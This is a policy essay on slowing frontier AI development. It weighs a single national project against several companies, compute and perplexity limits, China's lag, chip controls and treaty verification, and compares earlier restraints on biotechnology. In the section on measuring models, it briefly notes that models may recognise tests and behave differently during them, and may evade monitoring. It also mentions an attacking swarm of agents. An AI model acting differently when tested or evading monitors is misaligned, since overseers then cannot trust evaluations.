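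Whether one project would be more secure than five depends on how much harder thieves would try to steal from it. If they had an independent 10 percent chance of stealing the weights from each of five companies, they would have a 41 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A single project would be safer unless the extra attention raised its risk above 41 percent. Criminals seem unlikely to raise it that far, but China's intelligence services might, because they have far more resources and would have good reason to concentrate them on a single target.

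Forethought opposes a merger because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no equally capable Western rival to detect a hidden loyalty or report misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone outside would have weaker tools. It would also work more closely with the president than any of several companies could. The government could let many firms sell services based on the project's models and forbid the project from lobbying or buying media companies, but a powerful project might persuade or pressure officials to drop these policies. A company with competitors must keep serving its customers whatever the policy is.

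Forethought calls this only a best guess and says no one should be very confident that a merger would be good. It also assumes that government can regulate a race among several companies fairly well. So far, the US government has produced a voluntary agreement with no penalties.

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a startup should not be in charge of superintelligence. He doubts that private companies can keep its secrets from foreign spies, and he trusts the American constitution, with its courts, elections and military traditions, more than a chief executive and a company board. Voters can remove a president but not the head of OpenAI or Anthropic. A single government project could also slow down without first persuading four competitors to join it. If the alternative is an unregulated race that one company eventually wins,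 power would be just as concentrated, but held by someone unelected.

This argument is a good reason not to trust the winner of a race, but a less convincing reason to trust the government with the only project. Constitutional checks work largely because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and an automated government would have fewer people in a position to refuse. The dispute over Claude could happen only because Anthropic was independent enough to say no and take the Pentagon to court. Staff on a single government project who objected to mass surveillance could resign, but they could not set terms of use that limited what the government did with a frontier model.

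Several companies under one binding set of rules would keep most of the safety advantage of a merger while staying independent. The government could also help all of them protect their model weights. This arrangement would be easier to change, because companies can merge in an emergency, while a single project with no rival would be very hard to break up. If Congress keeps leaving the race unregulated, Aschenbrenner's case will grow stronger. But a Congress that cannot agree on rules for five companies would probably struggle to write good safeguards for one project more powerful than any of them.

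## Could a slowdown be enforced at home and abroad?

A rule that slows AI development has to limit something inspectors can measure, such as the compute that goes into a model, the capability of the finished model, or the speed at which AI does AI research. American regulators could at least inspect companies at home, but they would need Beijing's permission to inspect companies in China.

### Why compute limits wear away

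Compute is the easiest of these to check, because chips are physical objects that use a lot of electricity, and cloud providers know who rents them. Performing 10^26 operations in about 100 days takes 29,000 Nvidia H100 chips, at a typical rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each. The chips would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an electricity company. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above the same level, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

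How quickly a fixed limit weakens depends on how fast training methods improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one measure of capability, *C*, and related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*.

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the developer's algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The central estimates are *k* = 0.168 and Δ*b* = 0.297, which give a factor of about 6.

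| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | 7 megawatts |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | 1 megawatt |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | 0.2 megawatts |

By the third year, the chips would fit in 17 ordinary servers.

The sixfold figure is very rough. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* for only three families of Meta's models, and the results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement per year. At the top of that range, 4 × 10^22 operations would be enough after two years. The estimate also predates the acceleration of 2026. A regulator could lower the limit every year, but it would have to guess by how much, and a low enough limit would restrict universities and small companies that pose no danger.

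Anthropic's Jared Kaplan (2026) wrote in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those models therefore already fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although the law still covers Anthropic if it has trained even one model above the threshold. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) thought the company's largest models probably exceeded it.

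Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy less than 2 percent of OpenAI's chips for 100 days, so a limit on the largest run would leave nearly all of a company's compute free for experiments. Lifland prefers a cap on all the compute a company uses for AI research, which would restrict far more. This cap should also lose its effect more slowly, because developers also need compute to discover better algorithms.

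Such a cap requires separating research from a company's other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a draft definition that excludes narrow safety work and narrow product development. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research.

### Measuring the model instead

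OpenAI's chief scientist would limit how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its average loss over a text is its log-perplexity, which is lower when its predictions are better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens, because e^0.7 ≈ 2.

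In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's scores and proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. He expects new abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be.

That range is narrow at the current rate of progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken OpenAI 11 months at the old rate, but would take under seven weeks at the new one.

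Comparing loss across companies is harder than tracking it at one company. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 3. If one splits the word into two tokens and the other into three, their losses per token are 1.5 and 1. An evaluator could largely fix this by testing every company's models on the same text and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters.

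Deliberate cheating is a harder problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it passes any limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but probably not every subtler one. Companies would also store up better methods that the limit stopped them from using, much as they could store up chips during a pause, and those methods could leak to rivals.

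The largest gap is reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can cause its own alignment problems.

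He would instead combine measures of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new models is done by AI. Evaluators with inside access would check the results. These measures are closer to the actual dangers than compute or perplexity, but they are easier to dispute. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

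The speed of automated research is the least settled measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Outsiders need private data for all three, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about the company's acceleration. A waiting period before a company uses a new model in research is much easier to check, because an evaluator inside the company can see from the logs which model did which job on which day.

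Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit despite their criticisms of it, because developers could improve an imperfect standard over time. That seems right within the United States. Regulators would need to watch only a handful of companies, most of which rent chips from a few cloud providers, and a court can order them to hand over records. A company would also find it hard to cheat on compute, perplexity, capability tests and logs all at once, particularly if its employees could report it safely.

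### How long a lead lasts

If the United States passed such a law, China could ignore it. Epoch AI's index puts Chinese models about seven months behind on average, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine. The state newspaper China Daily puts the difference in performance at only about 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures are less contradictory than they sound, because a seven-month gap on Epoch AI's index is about 8 points, or 5 percent of the best models' score of around 170.

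Suppose the lead is 8 months, the American companies slow to half speed and the Chinese companies do not slow down. The gap then closes by half a month every month, so the lead lasts 16 months. More generally, if the lead is *L* months, the leaders move at a fraction *v* of their normal speed and their rivals at a fraction *r*, the lead lasts

*L* ÷ (*r* − *v*) months.

Over those 16 months, the American companies would make 8 months of progress, so they would have delayed themselves by only 8 months. If they stopped completely, they would lose their lead after 8 months, and the delay would be the same. As long as their rivals keep going at full speed, the leaders can delay themselves by exactly as much as their lead before losing it, however they spread the delay.

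The result changes if the rivals slow down too, whether by choice or because they lack chips:

| Rivals' speed | Leaders at half speed: lead lasts | Delay gained | Leaders stop: lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 75% | 32 months | 16 months | 11 months | 11 months |
| 60% | 80 months | 40 months | 13 months | 13 months |
| 50% | Indefinitely | No limit | 16 months | 16 months |

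If their rivals are slower, American developers gain more delay by working at half speed than by stopping. This favours Amodei's approach over an American pause, at least while China stays out of any agreement. It also means that slowing Chinese developers even slightly would be very valuable to supporters of pacing. However, the formula is based on steady progress, and a Chinese breakthrough or the theft of an American model could end the lead suddenly.

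### Chips as a brake

Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls while it negotiates. Chinese developers had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting capacity abroad. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

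The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. If release dates tracked progress, Moonshot would be moving at half speed, as in the bottom row of the table. But the report relies on unnamed sources and describes a complete loss of access, and Moonshot could make larger improvements in each release if it released models less often. Other Chinese developers may also have more chips in China.

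Congress may tighten chip controls further. On 3 December, legislators were considering stricter controls as part of the annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Mowshowitz also lists three bills that Amodei supports: the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act.

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the case for relying on chip controls. On Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese companies probably own computing power equal to at least 600,000 H100s, about twenty times what a 100-day run of 10^26 operations needs. That is enough to train a model like most of the 2026 Claude models, if they knew how. Chip controls probably limit the experiments that lead to better methods, and the number of customers a Chinese company can serve, more than they limit training runs. They also give China a strong reason to build its own chips, and the more it makes, the less leverage Washington has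 in any later negotiation.

### What China has agreed to

Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and early warnings of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The United States and China then agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) adds that they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

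The talks appear to cover AI in general, not only AI far beyond human ability. The American text uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", and the Chinese text says AI. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits.

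Neither the US nor China promised to limit anything. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi was more willing than Trump to talk about the danger and said that AI must develop under human control. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). On 11 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue had begun (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

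The channel could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might suspect an American attack, and a quick explanation could stop it from retaliating. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, but didn't sign their first limits on nuclear arsenals until 1972. Negotiators are unlikely to have nine years to agree on limits for AI.

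Chinese companies would also have to cooperate. At least one, Zhipu (now Z.ai), has accepted an international promise by signing the safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. But in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said his company was aiming for superintelligence. The number of companies is another difficulty. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier companies against a changing group of dozens in China. The Chinese government has more power over its companies than Washington has over American ones, so it could probably enforce a limit if it wanted one, but American negotiators would need proof that it was doing so.

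### How to check a treaty

A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced AI chip. Registration could start at the factory, because very few companies make these chips. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

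A registry would miss chips that have already been smuggled. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were as good as H100s, they would be enough for nearly five runs of 10^26 operations at once. A registry would also miss chips that China makes itself, unless China let inspectors into its factories.

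Inspectors who know where chips are would still need access to data centres to find out what the chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit describes one way to check. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model they were training, and the developer would declare the data and method it had used. Inspectors would then repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the training, and if repeating the declared steps from one snapshot did not produce the next, they would know the declaration was false.

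Reinforcement learning makes a slowdown harder to enforce. Much of its compute goes into having the model attempt tasks, which looks very similar to answering customers' questions. Inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn trade secrets or see military work. Governments are unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read their militaries' requests to an AI model.

The most complete proposal is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors those above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a registered facility open to inspection. The threshold is this low because 16 H100s would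 need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so nobody could quickly exceed the training limit with unregistered chips.

If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train now would take only 10^24 in about two and a half years. The draft treaty therefore also bans research into better training methods. This ban is its weakest part, because inspectors can count chips but could easily miss a researcher who works out an idea on a whiteboard and tests it on a few of them. Enforcement would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and the ban would restrict what scientists may study and publish more than many people who fear AI would readily accept. The paper proposing the treaty acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

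All these schemes become more urgent when training takes little compute. backslashN raises the concern that compute outside any monitoring system may already be enough to train dangerous models. This overstates the current risk, because a developer would also need Anthropic's methods to match its results with so little compute. But methods spread through leaks, departing employees and published papers, so chip-based verification will probably become less effective each year.

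### Three earlier attempts at restraint

In July 1974, eleven American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. They feared the experiments might create bacteria that could spread cancer genes or resist antibiotics. Scientists apparently kept to the moratorium. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants.

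This restraint was easier than restraint in AI would be. It lasted about seven months, few laboratories could do the work, and many of them depended on the same public funders. Nobody was selling a product yet, and Genentech, the first company built on gene splicing, was not founded until 1976. The scientists also knew what they were waiting for. A short, joint wait while developers agree on specific tests would resemble Asilomar much more than an open-ended ban would.

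The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate it, then secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting a system of inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets.

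The United States gave up little by complying with the Biological Weapons Convention, because it had already ended its offensive programme in 1969 and had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Soviet leaders saw more to gain from cheating and little chance of getting caught. The convention is the most worrying precedent for an AI treaty, since software research is at least as easy to hide as a weapons laboratory.

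The norm against editing human embryos for birth has done better. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Nobody has confirmed another such birth outside his experiment. But the norm did not stop He, and it worked afterwards partly because there was little reason to copy him. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead. Commercial interest is now growing, and in 2025 a startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

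| Case | Commercial value | Visibility of a violation | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing, 1974 | None yet | Low in the laboratory, high once scientists published | Few laboratories |
| Biological weapons | None, but possible military value | Low, because the laboratories look ordinary | Any country with a modern drug industry |
| Embryo editing | Small but growing | Low until someone announces a birth | Potentially thousands of fertility clinics |
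| Frontier AI | Very high, with military value too | High for large data centres, low for better algorithms | Five leading American companies and perhaps dozens in China |

AI differs from these cases mainly in its commercial value. A scientist who obeyed the 1974 moratorium lost a few months of work, whereas a company that stopped developing AI could lose most of its value. Peer pressure and professional shame are unlikely to be enough, so restraint would need inspectors and penalties, which none of the three cases had at the start.

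On the other hand, the largest AI data centres are easier to find than a single secret laboratory in the Soviet Union was in 1979. Satellites can see them being built, and very few factories make the chips inside them. This advantage lasts only as long as frontier models need large numbers of chips, so an inspection system would be much easier to set up in 2027 than in 2030.
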